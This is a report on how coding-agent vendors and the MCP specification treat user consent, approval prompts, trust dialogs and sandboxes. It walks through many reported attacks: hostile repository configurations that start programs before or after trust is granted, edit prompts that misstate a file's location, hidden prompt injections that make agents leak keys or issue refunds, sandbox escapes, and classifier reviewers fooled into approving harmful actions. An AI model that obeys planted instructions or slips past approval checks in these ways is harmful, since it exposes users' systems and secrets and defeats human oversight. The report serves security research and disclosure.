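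Mindgard answers that the dialog doesn't make clear that the grant extends to future commits by future contributors. An approval given in January also covers commits from a contractor who joins in July. Mindgard also doubts that a reviewer would notice one changed word in a configuration file within a forty-file change, especially if the reviewer doesn't know that the word decides which program starts. On prompt fatigue, it argues that these files rarely change once a project is set up, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. This estimate is plausible but not based on measurement.

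Mindgard also points to two precedents. The first is a flaw in Cursor that Check Point Research published in August 2025. Cursor tied the user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so an attacker could later change the command behind the name. Cursor fixed the flaw within thirteen days, and it received a CVE with a severity of 7.2. The second precedent is VS Code, where, according to its documentation, users must confirm their trust in an MCP server again after its configuration changes.

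Anthropic cited VS Code as a precedent for the opposite conclusion in its response to Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, published on 6 August 2026. Immersive, a cybersecurity training company, described a hypothetical open-source maintainer who trusted the project's folder months earlier. A stranger proposes a bug fix. The maintainer switches to the stranger's branch, a separate line of changes not yet merged into the main project, and opens Claude Code to help review it. Before the maintainer types anything, Claude Code starts a program that the stranger listed as an MCP server. The program started even if the user had not signed in to Claude.

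Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, because trusting a folder covers its configuration and "content subsequently checked out into it, including other branches". It called this the same model as VS Code's Workspace Trust, which does not ask again when new content arrives. It also did not consider the missing sign-in important, since the servers start under the trust grant, not the user's Anthropic account.

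Both accounts of VS Code can be right, because the editor has separate controls for folders and MCP servers. Anthropic's comparison is sound for the folder control, which does not ask the user again. But the program in Immersive's test was an MCP server, for which VS Code would have asked for confirmation.

The branch case is also harder for Anthropic to answer than Mindgard's. In Mindgard's scenario, the hostile change has usually passed through the project's normal process, so Anthropic's advice to rely on code review makes some sense. But Immersive's maintainer was carrying out that review, and the advice doesn't help someone who starts checking a stranger's work by opening it with the agent.

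Immersive acknowledges that Anthropic applied its threat model correctly but disputes the model, arguing that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone ever opens against it. Immersive doesn't explain why the user wasn't asked about each server in its test. Adversa's project had to approve its own server in a settings file, but Immersive describes a single file that lists the server. Anthropic did not challenge the point in its reply.

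Mindgard and Immersive propose nearly the same remedy. When the user grants trust, the client would record a fingerprint of each configuration file, which is a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. At the next start, the client would check the files against these fingerprints. If any had changed, it would show the user what changed and ask for trust again. Mindgard would also show who made the change. It reports that Codex already computes such a fingerprint but doesn't use it to withdraw old trust.

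Immersive concedes that some users would click through the new prompt too, and that an attacker already on the machine could alter the stored fingerprints. Datadog lists editor tasks, environment settings and ordinary programs in the repository among the things that can affect what runs, so a client that checked only the MCP file would miss several routes of attack. Mindgard's version also checks any files that the configuration refers to, which covers more of these routes but prompts the user more often.

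### Opening a project as consent

The claim that the user agreed is weakest in the remaining closed reports, because the developer saw no prompt before the code ran. The developer had only obtained a project and opened it.

One such report concerned Cursor's command-line agent, which can work in a fresh copy of a project, called a worktree, so that it doesn't touch the developer's own files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Manifold Security found that the agent prepared this copy by running whatever command a file in the project specified. The agent ran the command before showing the trust dialog, and outside the sandbox even when the developer had turned the sandbox on.

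Manifold reported this on 20 July 2026. Three days later Cursor released a build that moved the command behind the trust dialog, and six days after that the report was closed as informative. Cursor's reasons, according to Manifold, were that the attack requires the user to clone or open an attacker's project and that the report had not demonstrated a way around workspace trust. The second reason is hard to reconcile with a fix that made the command wait for the user's trust. Whoever closed the report may not have known what the engineers had changed, as seems to have happened with Wiz and Anthropic.

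Manifold responds to the first reason by saying that people use coding agents specifically to work on projects they have cloned. Cursor had also accepted a flaw with the same precondition a year earlier. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) describes a cloned project whose MCP configuration ran a command without warning as soon as the user opened the project in Cursor's command-line agent, and rates the flaw 8.8. Manifold says the command was in a different file in each finding but could do the same things.

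Cursor published no advisory for the 2026 fix and did not list the build in its July changelog. Manifold also says the setup command still runs outside the sandbox on current builds, although it now runs after the trust dialog. A developer who trusts a project but keeps the sandbox on as a precaution is therefore not protected from that command.

Cursor does have a reason to want fewer approval prompts at this step. In *New /worktree waits for approval due to sandbox*, a thread on its forum about the same feature in the editor, a user complained that the prompts made Cursor "unusable", and staff replied that they were working to remove them.

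The other Cursor dispute lasted much longer and led to the company's clearest statement of principle. On 15 December 2025, Mindgard told Cursor that its Windows editor would run any program in a project's main folder that had the same name as the version-control tool the editor was looking for. Opening the folder was enough to run the program, and no prompt appeared before or after. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) describes what followed. An automation failure kept the report out of Cursor's bug bounty programme for a month. On 16 January, after Mindgard resubmitted the report, HackerOne closed it as informative and out of scope, then reopened it the same day after staff reproduced the flaw. From February to April, Mindgard asked Cursor for updates and received no answer. Mindgard published the details on 14 July.

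Mindgard had weaker evidence that the flaw was still there at publication than the headline suggested. Its founder confirmed to The Hacker News (2026) that the newest version Mindgard had tested dated from April.

Cursor replied the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), citing a "shared responsibility model for workspace and agent-context inputs". Under this model, customers decide which projects, prompts, MCP servers and tools to bring in, and Cursor gives them controls for doing so. Its bounty programme generally excludes flaws that depend on a malicious input already being present. Cursor called the practical risk limited because the attack worked only on Windows and needed a program with one exact name. It took responsibility for not answering Mindgard, and recommended the editor's Workspace Trust feature to customers who open potentially malicious projects.

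Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) accepts that a vendor and its customers can share responsibility, but only if customers get to make the decisions they are held responsible for: "Shared responsibility depends upon software exposing the decisions users are expected to make." Developers open unfamiliar code to find out whether it is safe, and they expect that looking at a folder will not run its contents.

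Workspace Trust was a poor answer to that. According to an October 2025 copy of Cursor's documentation, the feature was off by default. The documentation warns that the restricted mode for untrusted folders "breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for", and recommends a basic text editor for such projects. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) showed that, with the feature off, a project's own tasks could run as soon as someone opened the folder. Cursor therefore never asked customers who kept the default settings whether they trusted a folder before its tasks could run.

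Other vendors had received the same kind of report. The Hacker News reports that the security company Cymulate found that GitHub's Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI and the Codex desktop app ran programs supplied by a project at startup. Copilot CLI did so before the trust dialog appeared. GitHub paid a bounty and then lowered the severity, and Google agreed that the finding was valid, but neither had released a fix by 4 June. OpenAI closed the Codex report as not applicable, reasoning that an attacker who can replace the version-control program already controls the system. In Cymulate's scenario, however, the hostile program came with the project, and the attacker replaced nothing on the system. Cursor closed Cymulate's report on its command-line agent as informative after eight days, saying that such findings "lack an attack vector".

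On 17 July, three days after Mindgard published, VulnCheck, a company authorised to assign CVE numbers, assigned one to the Cursor editor flaw. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 and counts opening the project as the only user action needed. Cursor later stopped the editor from searching the open folder for the program, and in August it added a note to its statement telling users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

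Cursor's statement of 15 July may have defended behaviour that the company had already changed, without mentioning the change. A customer wrote in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, another thread on Cursor's forum, that press reports quoted Cursor as having addressed the issue on 13 July. The customer's security team had paused its use of Cursor, and the customer could find nothing official to show them. Cursor confirmed in the thread that the behaviour had changed, and called the criticism of its communication fair.

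## What rules do vendors apply, and how consistently?

Vendors who closed these reports usually cited a rule that put the finding out of scope, outside the threat model, or on the customer's side of a shared responsibility. Often, though, the vendor has published little about approval prompts. Anthropic has published the most, and even its rules don't settle the kind of case that Wiz reported.

### Anthropic's bounty policy

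Anthropic's bounty policy on HackerOne, updated on 7 May 2026, still accepts reports of ways to run a command without triggering Claude Code's approval prompt. However, Anthropic is working on a general fix and expects to close many such reports as duplicates. When it closes a report as a duplicate, Anthropic still acknowledges that the flaw is real, but it pays only the first person to report it.

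Anthropic treats accept-edits mode differently. If another program later runs a file that the agent edited in this mode, Anthropic considers that "the responsibility of the user" who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability. A month later, it nevertheless reduced this risk by making accept-edits mode ask before writing files that can run code.

Under the policy, Anthropic may also pay $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads the company to describe a security risk in its documentation. Such reports fall between vulnerabilities and informative reports, because Anthropic agrees that users should know about the risk but doesn't have to change any code.

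Anthropic was already making such payments before May. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes an October 2025 report by Aonan Guan, who also made the complaint about Claude Code's network sandbox. Guan showed that text planted in a proposed code change could make Anthropic's automated security reviewer post secret keys in a public comment. Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid $100, and revised the "security considerations" in its documentation. It published no advisory and assigned no CVE. Anthropic seems to have based the payment on how little it decided to change, not on the potential harm reflected in the rating.

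The May policy has no clause on harm that follows an approval. It doesn't exclude flaws that need a click from the user, and it doesn't distinguish prompts that describe the action correctly from those that misdescribe it. Two of its standard exclusions are relevant, but they support different conclusions. Anthropic excludes social engineering, which could be read broadly enough to cover a hostile project that fools a developer. It also excludes clickjacking, in which a web page tricks visitors into clicking something other than what they see, but only "on pages with no sensitive actions", so clickjacking on a sensitive page remains eligible even though the victim clicked. Anthropic probably wrote both exclusions with websites in mind, and it mentions neither in its published replies to Wiz and Checkmarx.

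The May text also contains no exclusion for links, although Adversa reports that Anthropic cited one when it rejected SymJack. The exclusion may have been in another version of the rules or in separate guidance for researchers.

Wiz's report arrived in February, and Anthropic judges older reports by the policy in force at the time. Anthropic (2026) closed its earlier disclosure programme on 7 May. That programme's rules covered internet-facing systems and websites, and had no clause on permission prompts or auto-approval. Guan's bounty shows that Anthropic was also paying for reports by then, possibly under more specific rules. But nobody could have learned Claude Code's threat model from the public disclosure programme, so Wiz had little means of predicting the answer "outside our current threat model".

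### The wording of Claude Code's security page

Users are more likely to read a product's documentation than its bounty rules, and in the documentation Anthropic did name a boundary. Anthropic's *Security*, the page that describes Claude Code's protections, has changed several times:

| Copy | How Anthropic described writing outside the working folder |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Impossible "without explicit permission"; the limit creates "a clear security boundary" |
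| Anthropic, November 2025, at another address | Impossible, with no exception mentioned; "a clear security boundary" |
| Anthropic, 8 June 2026 | Same as October 2025 |
| Anthropic, 24 August 2026 | Impossible in Manual mode without explicit permission; no mention of a security boundary |
| Anthropic, 24 November 2026 | In Manual mode, Claude Code asks first; "The boundary is a permission prompt" |

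The November 2025 copy may simply have been out of date, since the October one already had the exception.

When Anthropic rejected Wiz's report, Anthropic's documentation described the edge of the folder as a security boundary. Anthropic may have used the term more loosely than Microsoft does for Windows. Still, a user could have read that the agent couldn't write outside the folder without explicit permission, approved an edit to a file inside the folder, and ended up with a change outside it. "Explicit permission" most naturally means permission for the write that takes place, which the user had not given.

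The newest wording describes the boundary's limits more openly and directs users to sandboxing if they want the operating system to restrict commands. But it would not justify dismissing GhostApproval either. Anthropic still promises that in Manual mode the client will ask before its file tools write outside the folder, and the client isn't asking for that permission when its prompt names a file inside the folder.

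Anthropic was introducing auto mode more widely over the same months, so it had to limit many of the page's promises to Manual mode. That explains the change as well as a retreat prompted by Wiz's July publication would.

The copies from October 2025 to August 2026 also make users "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". This supports Anthropic's answer to Checkmarx's second report better than its answer to Wiz, because reviewing the dialog would not have told the developer in Wiz's scenario where the link led.

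### OpenAI's sandbox and its bounty scope

OpenAI puts more weight on the sandbox. According to a May 2026 copy of its *Agent approvals & security*, a local Codex session by default has no network access and can write only to the current workspace. Within this sandbox, the recommended setting for a version-controlled folder lets the agent edit files and run commands without asking. Codex asks the user for approval when the agent needs to go beyond those limits.

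An approval prompt in Codex is often a request for an exception to the sandbox. Even inside the workspace, the sandbox makes the folder that holds Codex's own configuration read-only. OpenAI also lets users send approval requests to a reviewer agent, which considers only actions that already need approval. The agent denies actions it rates as critical risks, and if the review breaks down, the action doesn't run.

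OpenAI's bounty rules, in a copy from November 2025, have no rule on actions that the user approved. They exclude issues with the content of model prompts and responses unless the issues have a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. OpenAI pays nothing for findings rated P5, the rating that Mindgard later received. OpenAI's *Security Policy* (2026), added to the Codex project in February, refers researchers to the same bounty programme.

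In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for harms that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injections that hijack an agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. An attack like Checkmarx's, which did not work on every run, would have to meet that threshold. According to SecurityWeek, researchers may test Codex, among other products. OpenAI doesn't state in its announcement whether an attack still qualifies if the user approved the harmful action.

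OpenAI has fixed some holes in the Codex sandbox and declined to fix others. In 2025 it fixed a flaw that could let the sandbox take its boundary from a folder the model had chosen. According to OpenAI's advisory, copied by the vulnerability database exploitDog with a severity of 8.6, the boundary now depends on where the user started the session. The model's output therefore can't move it.

OpenAI rejected a report of another sandbox escape as out of scope for its bounty programme. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a malicious project that could break out of the sandbox and run code with the user's rights when Codex processed it. The Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme run by the security company TrendAI, reported the flaw on 24 February. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by 6 April and rejected the report a week later.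 The Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not accept bounties and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI answered that the flaw was "not in the default Codex product surface", and the Zero Day Initiative published the case on 28 April.

A bounty's scope determines which reports the vendor will pay for, not whether the software is faulty, and a vendor can still fix a flaw that it won't pay for. Anthropic explicitly describes its exclusions as exclusions from rewards. OpenAI's second reason, about the default product, does concern the software, but a user who had turned on the affected feature would still have expected the sandbox to work.

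OpenAI has also fixed a flaw that required the victim to visit a malicious page or open a malicious file. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026), published on 10 September, describes the flaw, a weakness in how Codex handled configuration files that was found through the Pwn2Own hacking contest. OpenAI had closed Cymulate's report on the Codex desktop app as not applicable, and that attack also began with the victim opening an attacker's material. The need to open something hostile therefore can't explain why OpenAI treated the two reports differently, though the flaws may have differed in other ways.

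### Google, GitHub and Cursor

Google published a list of known issues for Antigravity shortly after launching the product in November 2025, according to the Embrace The Red blog post *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. By default, Antigravity's model decided whether a command was safe to run without asking the user, and calls to MCP tools had no approval step. Google documented the resulting problems after researchers began reporting them. The list included data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the browser agent (Willison, 2025). Google was working on fixes but would not pay for further reports of either problem.

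A vendor that lists a known issue admits the fault, which serves users better than calling the report "informative". Google did not do this with every early report. Willison quotes a researcher whose report Google marked as intended behaviour. Agentpedia, a guide site and a weaker source, describes a report that a hostile project could plant a lasting backdoor once the user had marked the folder as trusted. Google reportedly closed that report on 21 November 2025 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and reopened it after the details became public. If so, Google briefly took about the same position as Anthropic on harm that follows a trust decision.

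Google was clearer about its strictest setting. Antigravity's secure mode runs commands in a sandbox, limits network access and stops the agent from writing code outside the working folder. CyberScoop reported that researchers got around these limits through a file-search tool that Antigravity classed as a native system tool, and that Google has since patched the flaw. Users who choose secure mode have been told what it will prevent, so almost anyone would call a failure to prevent it a bypass.

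The evidence on GitHub is mostly about how it handled reports. According to The Next Web, Guan reported that Copilot Agent could act on instructions in a bug report that the web page hid from human readers, so a developer who assigned the report to Copilot saw nothing unusual. GitHub first dismissed Guan's finding as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", two answers that are hard to reconcile, then paid Guan $500 in March 2026 but published no advisory. Google also paid Guan for a related finding without publishing an advisory, so in these cases users were no better informed than if the vendors had rejected the reports.

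Cursor said in July 2026 that its bounty programme generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious input already being present. Taken literally, this rule would exclude almost every prompt injection and every hostile project. Cursor has nevertheless accepted several flaws of this kind, including its version of GhostApproval.

### Code that ran before the user answered

The advisories are a better test of consistency than the policies. Anthropic has been most consistent about code that runs before the user answers the trust dialog. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), published on 3 October and rated 8.8, covers a flaw in the dialog that let a project's code run before the user accepted. An attack required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, but Anthropic didn't count that as consent. It took the same view in the later case, where a project could send out access keys before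 the user answered.

In the most recent example, CVE-2026-40068, a hostile project could pass itself off as part of a folder the user had already trusted, according to NIST, which maintains the US National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code then skipped the trust dialog and ran commands that the project had set up as hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84, and the CVE record appeared on 5 May 2026.

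Together with Mindgard's and Immersive's reports, this shows fairly precisely that Anthropic ties trust to a folder. It counts a project that borrows another folder's trust as a vulnerability, but not new content that arrives inside the trusted folder, whoever wrote it. The rule is coherent and easy for a client to apply, but users may not understand their decision the same way. The user in Immersive's example, who was reviewing a stranger's branch, probably wouldn't.

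Anthropic may have been less consistent about disclosure. In a DEV Community post that has not been confirmed elsewhere, a security vendor claims that Anthropic quietly patched further flaws in December 2025 that let code run before the dialog appeared, and that the details became public only on 30 April 2026.

OpenAI and Cursor applied different rules. Both closed reports from Cymulate about programs that a project could start without the user agreeing to anything.

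### Two unclear trust dialogs

On 3 September 2025, days after Checkmarx sent its reports, Anthropic published an advisory about the wording of a trust dialog. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 @anthropic-ai/claude-code* (2025), a copy in a security company's database, lists it as high severity, with no CVE. Claude Code asked users, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" Choosing to proceed also let the client execute files in the folder without further confirmation, which the dialog did not properly explain. Anthropic accepted that this "may not have been clear to a user" and rewrote the warning.

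The advisory mentions no change other than the wording. The code ran after the user had agreed to the dialog, but Anthropic still treated the result as a vulnerability because the user might not have understood what agreeing allowed. Adversa made almost exactly the same argument in TrustFall eight months later, and Anthropic replied that accepting the dialog was consent to the project's entire configuration.

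The best justification for the difference is that the dialog had improved. By the time of TrustFall, it told users that Claude Code could "read, edit, and execute files here", whereas the 2025 dialog did not mention execution. A vendor can also reasonably refuse to list every way a trusted project might run code, because the list would be long, it would change with each release, and few people would read it.

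This justification is only partly convincing. The fault in 2025 was that users weren't told files could run *without additional confirmation*. The wording Adversa quotes from the 2026 dialog discloses that Claude Code can execute files, but Claude Code normally asks before running a command in Manual mode, so a user could easily assume it would ask here too. Anthropic had also removed a more specific warning about MCP servers, along with an option to trust the folder without them. The 2026 dialog was therefore clearer than the one Anthropic called a vulnerability but vaguer than one it used in between.

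Anthropic's reported answer to Adversa was about where the boundary lay, not whether users understood it. Anthropic might say that it judges a dialog by what a reasonable user would gather from it, and that the 2026 version passes. That standard would be defensible and would explain both decisions, but neither side has tested what users understood.

Checkmarx's second report fits this pattern less closely. The September 2025 advisory concerned Anthropic's own unclear wording, which was fixed by rewriting a sentence. In Checkmarx's test, an attacker supplied the text that filled the screen, so a fix would have meant limiting or rearranging what the dialog displays. That is more work, but the fault is still in how the client presents a decision, and the September advisory is a precedent for treating such a fault as a vulnerability.

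### Google's new trust model

In April 2026, Google changed where it draws the security boundary. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, reproduces Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, published on 24 April with the maximum severity score of 10.0. A copy by the security company Corgea, *Gemini CLI*, adds the identifier CVE-2026-12537. The advisory covers two faults, both in settings where the tool ran without a person approving each action.

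- On automated build servers, Gemini CLI had trusted the project folder without being told to and loaded its settings. If the server was checking a stranger's proposed change, the stranger's settings could run code. Gemini CLI now requires someone to declare the folder trusted beforehand, as it already did in interactive use.
- In a mode that approves every action automatically, Gemini CLI had ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands. Someone who had permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted all of them. Gemini CLI now enforces the list in that mode too.

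Google published these changes with a critical rating and credited researchers from Novee Security and Pillar Security, although it describes them as an update to "harden" the tool, the word a vendor would use if it were not admitting a vulnerability. It also accepted that existing workflows would break. Some may fail silently because commands that used to run no longer do.

The new trust rule requires the owner of an automated workflow to decide whether to trust its folder. If the workflow handles only trusted contributions, the owner declares the folder trusted. If it handles strangers' contributions, the owner is supposed to follow Google's guidance on securing the workflow before doing so. This is better than treating a folder as trusted without anyone's approval. But any later harm then counts as having happened after consent, and the declaration doesn't show whether the owner secured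 the workflow first. The advisory doesn't change Google's answer to Mindgard that trust in a folder covers whatever later appears there.

Anthropic documented as a property of its tool nearly the same behaviour that Google removed in a critical fix. As of August 2026, Anthropic's security page stated that Claude Code does not verify trust when it runs non-interactively, the same gap that Adversa used in its build-server test. Anthropic could fairly argue that administrators could have known about the exception because it was documented. Google's 10.0 rating also covers the ignored command list, so Google might have scored the automatic trust lower by itself.

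Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports a comparison of Anthropic and Google by Elad Meged of Novee Security, who had reported flaws to both. Meged found several ways to extract secrets from Anthropic's agent for automated code review. Anthropic patched and paid for each one, but Meged says each patch changed what the client considered safe and so showed where to look next. He credits Anthropic with good faith and careful fixes, but thinks paying for one bypass at a time makes an exposure look closed when it isn't. Google titled its change an "Update to the Trust Model", which Meged considers a more accurate description of the problem.

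Meged has an interest in this contrast, as one of the people whose work led to Google's advisory, but it is still useful for anyone trying to understand a vendor's rules. Users and researchers have to infer the boundary from a series of separate fixes, whereas Google explained in its advisory the old rule, the new rule, and what they had to do.

The table sorts the vendors' decisions by the user's part in what happened. Anthropic appears on both sides of the row for misleading consent.

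| User's part | Vendor accepted a fault | Vendor declined, or left it to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before consent | Anthropic: project code ran before the trust dialog, or the dialog never appeared. Google: Gemini CLI trusted folders on build servers unasked. | OpenAI: the Codex desktop app ran a project's program at startup. Cursor: a similar report on its command-line agent. |
| Misleading consent | Anthropic: the 2025 trust dialog did not explain that files could run. Google: Antigravity's edit prompt gave the wrong location. | Anthropic: an edit prompt gave the wrong location; a long command hid its harmful part; the TrustFall dialog did not mention MCP servers. |
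| After consent | Amazon: a project's configuration ran commands once the user had trusted the folder. Cursor: the command behind an approved MCP server could change. | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google: a project's configuration changed after the user had trusted the folder. |
| Auto-approval | Anthropic: writes outside the folder in accept-edits mode. Google: Gemini CLI ignored the user's list of permitted commands. | Anthropic: other programs ran files that the agent had edited inside the folder. |

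## What do agent protocols require of clients, and what may clients skip?

The vendors' own rules leave much about approval prompts open, so a shared standard would help. MCP, which Anthropic created and other vendors have adopted, comes closest. Its specification recommends that clients ask the user before calling a tool, but a client that never asks can still comply.

An MCP server gives the client a list of tools, such as one that searches a database or one that sends email, with a name and description for each. It runs a tool when the client sends a call. Any approval prompt comes before that call, so the server has no part in it.

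### MUST, SHOULD and a lower-case "must"

*Tools*, a page in the Model Context Protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. Developers may build any interface for this, because the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". However, *Tools* warns that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. It also recommends that applications show users which tools the model can reach, signal when a tool runs, and ask for confirmation.

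The capitalized keywords in the MCP specification have the meanings defined in RFC 2119, a 1997 document that many internet standards rely on. MUST marks an absolute requirement, so a product that ignores one does not comply. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

A vendor has an obvious reason to skip approval prompts if its users asked for unattended operation and its client confines the agent to a sandbox. Google's reason for releasing the first version of Antigravity without an approval step for MCP tools is harder to guess. Vendors don't have to publish their reasons, and nobody is responsible for judging them.

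The overview page is much firmer. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), the overview for the first version, includes the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". (In MCP, the host is the application the user sees and the client is a connector inside it, though the tools page uses "client" loosely for both.) The sentence was still in the overview in mid-July 2026, and in the draft of the next version. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes in the July revision, lists no change to the consent wording.

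But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives the key words their special meaning "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". By that convention, the sentence is a principle, not a requirement. The page then says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The only capitalized key word there is SHOULD, which applies to several recommendations for implementors, including building robust consent flows.

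The two pages are therefore consistent, but only for readers who know the convention. Anyone else would conclude from the overview that consent is required. A researcher who quotes that sentence from the overview to a vendor will probably lose the argument, even though its ordinary meaning supports them.

The advice also narrows from one passage to the next. The overview covers "any tool", and the warning on the tools page covers "operations". The security considerations at the end of that page recommend confirmation only for "sensitive operations", which developers have to identify themselves. A client that asks before deleting records but not before reading them follows the security considerations but not the overview.

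The MCP specification also leaves unclear how often the user has to agree. The overview says users should understand what each tool does "before authorizing its use", which suggests one decision per tool. But the tools page also recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent accidental or deliberate data leaks. Inputs can change with every call, so a client that asks once and shows nothing on later calls isn't following that advice. A server may also change its list of tools over time. The specification recommends that the server notify clients when this happens, but it does not ask clients to renew the user's consent when a tool's definition changes.

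These requirements have hardly changed since November 2024, when Model Context Protocol's first tools page gave the same warning, which the June 2025 and November 2025 revisions repeat. Over the same period, vendors added modes that ask users for approval much less often. The maintainers still write as if consent always happens. In a post about the July release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team introduced interfaces that a server can display inside the client, and promised that any action started there takes "the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call", but that path has no consent step in a client that doesn't ask about tool calls.

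### Where MCP is strict

Most of the mandatory security requirements on the tools page apply to servers, which MUST validate inputs, control access, limit how often callers use a tool and sanitise outputs.

MCP clients MUST treat tool annotations, the labels a server attaches to describe a tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client might sensibly auto-approve tools that only read data, but a hostile server can put a read-only label on a tool that deletes things. A client that skipped the approval prompt because of an untrusted server's label would break one of MCP's few firm rules, and a researcher who reported this would have a better case than one who reported only that a prompt was missing.

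MCP is also strict about installing local servers. Some clients let a user add one with a single click, for example from a link. A local server is a program, so the click can run whatever command the author of the link chose. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed that clients ask first, and the proposal is now final. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* sets out the result. Before connecting such a server, the client MUST:

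- show the exact command, with its arguments and "without truncation";
- identify the step as potentially dangerous because it runs code on the user's machine;
- require explicit approval;
- let the user cancel.

The document also recommends, but does not require, that clients highlight risky commands and run local servers in a sandbox. Delimarsky pointed out that VS Code and Cursor already had dialogs for one-click installation, so the rule was meant to bring other clients up to the same standard. He also admitted that users may approve malicious commands despite the warnings, and that a skilled attacker may make a command look legitimate.

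As Delimarsky worded it, this rule probably doesn't cover TrustFall, Adversa's finding that accepting a trust dialog could start a project's own MCP servers. The rule applies to clients that offer "one-click" configuration, and a vendor can answer that trusting a folder is not installing a server. Delimarsky did name code repositories among the channels attackers could use to spread hostile configurations, so he had something like this danger in mind. If the rule did apply, none of the four dialogs Adversa examined would pass, since even the most informative listed the servers' names but not their commands.

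Even if the rule covered ordinary commands, it would not have helped against Checkmarx's attack, because Claude Code had not shortened the hostile command, which was just longer than the screen.

MCP's security guidance is stricter about another kind of consent screen. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens to another company's online service, and the user agrees once that the go-between may use their account. If the go-between then relies on that agreement for a new client, an attacker's client can get into the account without the user being asked again. The guidance treats this as an attack, not as a consequence of the user's earlier choice. The go-between MUST record consent separately for each client, rather than just recording that the user has consented. Its consent page MUST name the client, list the access the client is requesting, show where the credentials will go, and prevent other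 web pages from embedding it to trick the user into clicking.

Mindgard and Immersive both complained that vendors stretched a user's earlier agreement to a trust dialog to cover something the user had never seen. Consent is easier to define for an online account than for a folder, because a service can list its permissions. Still, the MCP specification sets out what the user must see and for whom the consent is valid when consent guards an online account, but only recommends user approval for tool calls, which can do as much damage.

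The remaining place where consent comes up is sampling, which lets a server ask the client's model to generate text, optionally using tools. The overview in force until July 2026 said that users "must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests", again with a lower-case "must". The detailed page, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, says a human SHOULD be able to deny them. Its diagrams show the user reviewing the request, the proposed tool calls and the final answer, but none of those steps is binding.

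The July revision deprecates sampling but keeps it in the specification for at least twelve months. MCP's guidance is for servers to call a model provider directly instead. This removes the inconsistency because the user's client is no longer involved. A server that calls its own model has no reason to ask the client's user for approval, and the user may never learn of the call.

### Who turned the prompts off?

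A vendor can most easily justify skipping approval prompts by saying that the user wanted it. The strength of that justification depends on who made the choice, which varies by client.

Users most clearly choose to work with fewer approval prompts when they pick a mode for a session, such as Gemini CLI's mode that approves every action or Claude Code's accept-edits mode. Anthropic's bounty policy already puts some of the consequences of accept-edits mode on the user. A Codex user who follows OpenAI's recommended setting has only partly chosen to have fewer prompts. Because Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, someone who has never opened the settings can be working without most prompts.

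A project can sometimes also influence whether the user is asked for approval, so an attacker may be the one reducing the prompts. TrustFall worked that way in Claude Code, as did the build-server flaw that Google fixed in Gemini CLI. Codex's read-only configuration folder makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own restrictions during a session. VS Code leaves the approval of MCP servers to the user, as did Cursor's command-line agent in Adversa's later test.

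If a project file turned off the approval prompts, the vendor can't claim that the user chose to go without them. It can claim at most that the user trusted the folder, which is a broader and more doubtful kind of consent.

Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer agent are models that review actions in place of the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers at the AI Now Institute got automatic review in both products to judge a harmful action safe. The researchers told both companies, while noting that their report fell outside the companies' disclosure policies.

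A classifier isn't the "human in the loop" of the MCP warning, even if it denies more bad actions than a tired person would. The warning recommends confirmation prompts as the way to keep a human involved, so a client in auto mode seems to have set that recommendation aside, though it has a decent reason if the classifier works well. One could argue that the user can still deny a call by interrupting the session or writing a rule in advance, but that stretches the warning's wording.

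### Each side can point to the other

Suppose a shop connects its order system to an MCP server with a tool that issues refunds. The developer knows that clients should show tool inputs and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, so the server has no confirmation step. A support worker, whose client is in an auto-approval mode, asks an agent to summarise the day's complaints. One complaint contains planted text that causes the agent to send the complaint's author a large refund without showing the worker a prompt.

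The server's developer can say that the call was valid because it came with the worker's credentials, its inputs were well formed, and the worker is allowed to issue refunds. The client's vendor can say that the user had accepted automatic approval, and that a shop that wanted a limit on refunds should have built one into its server. MCP's maintainers can say that they recommended a human check and cannot enforce it.

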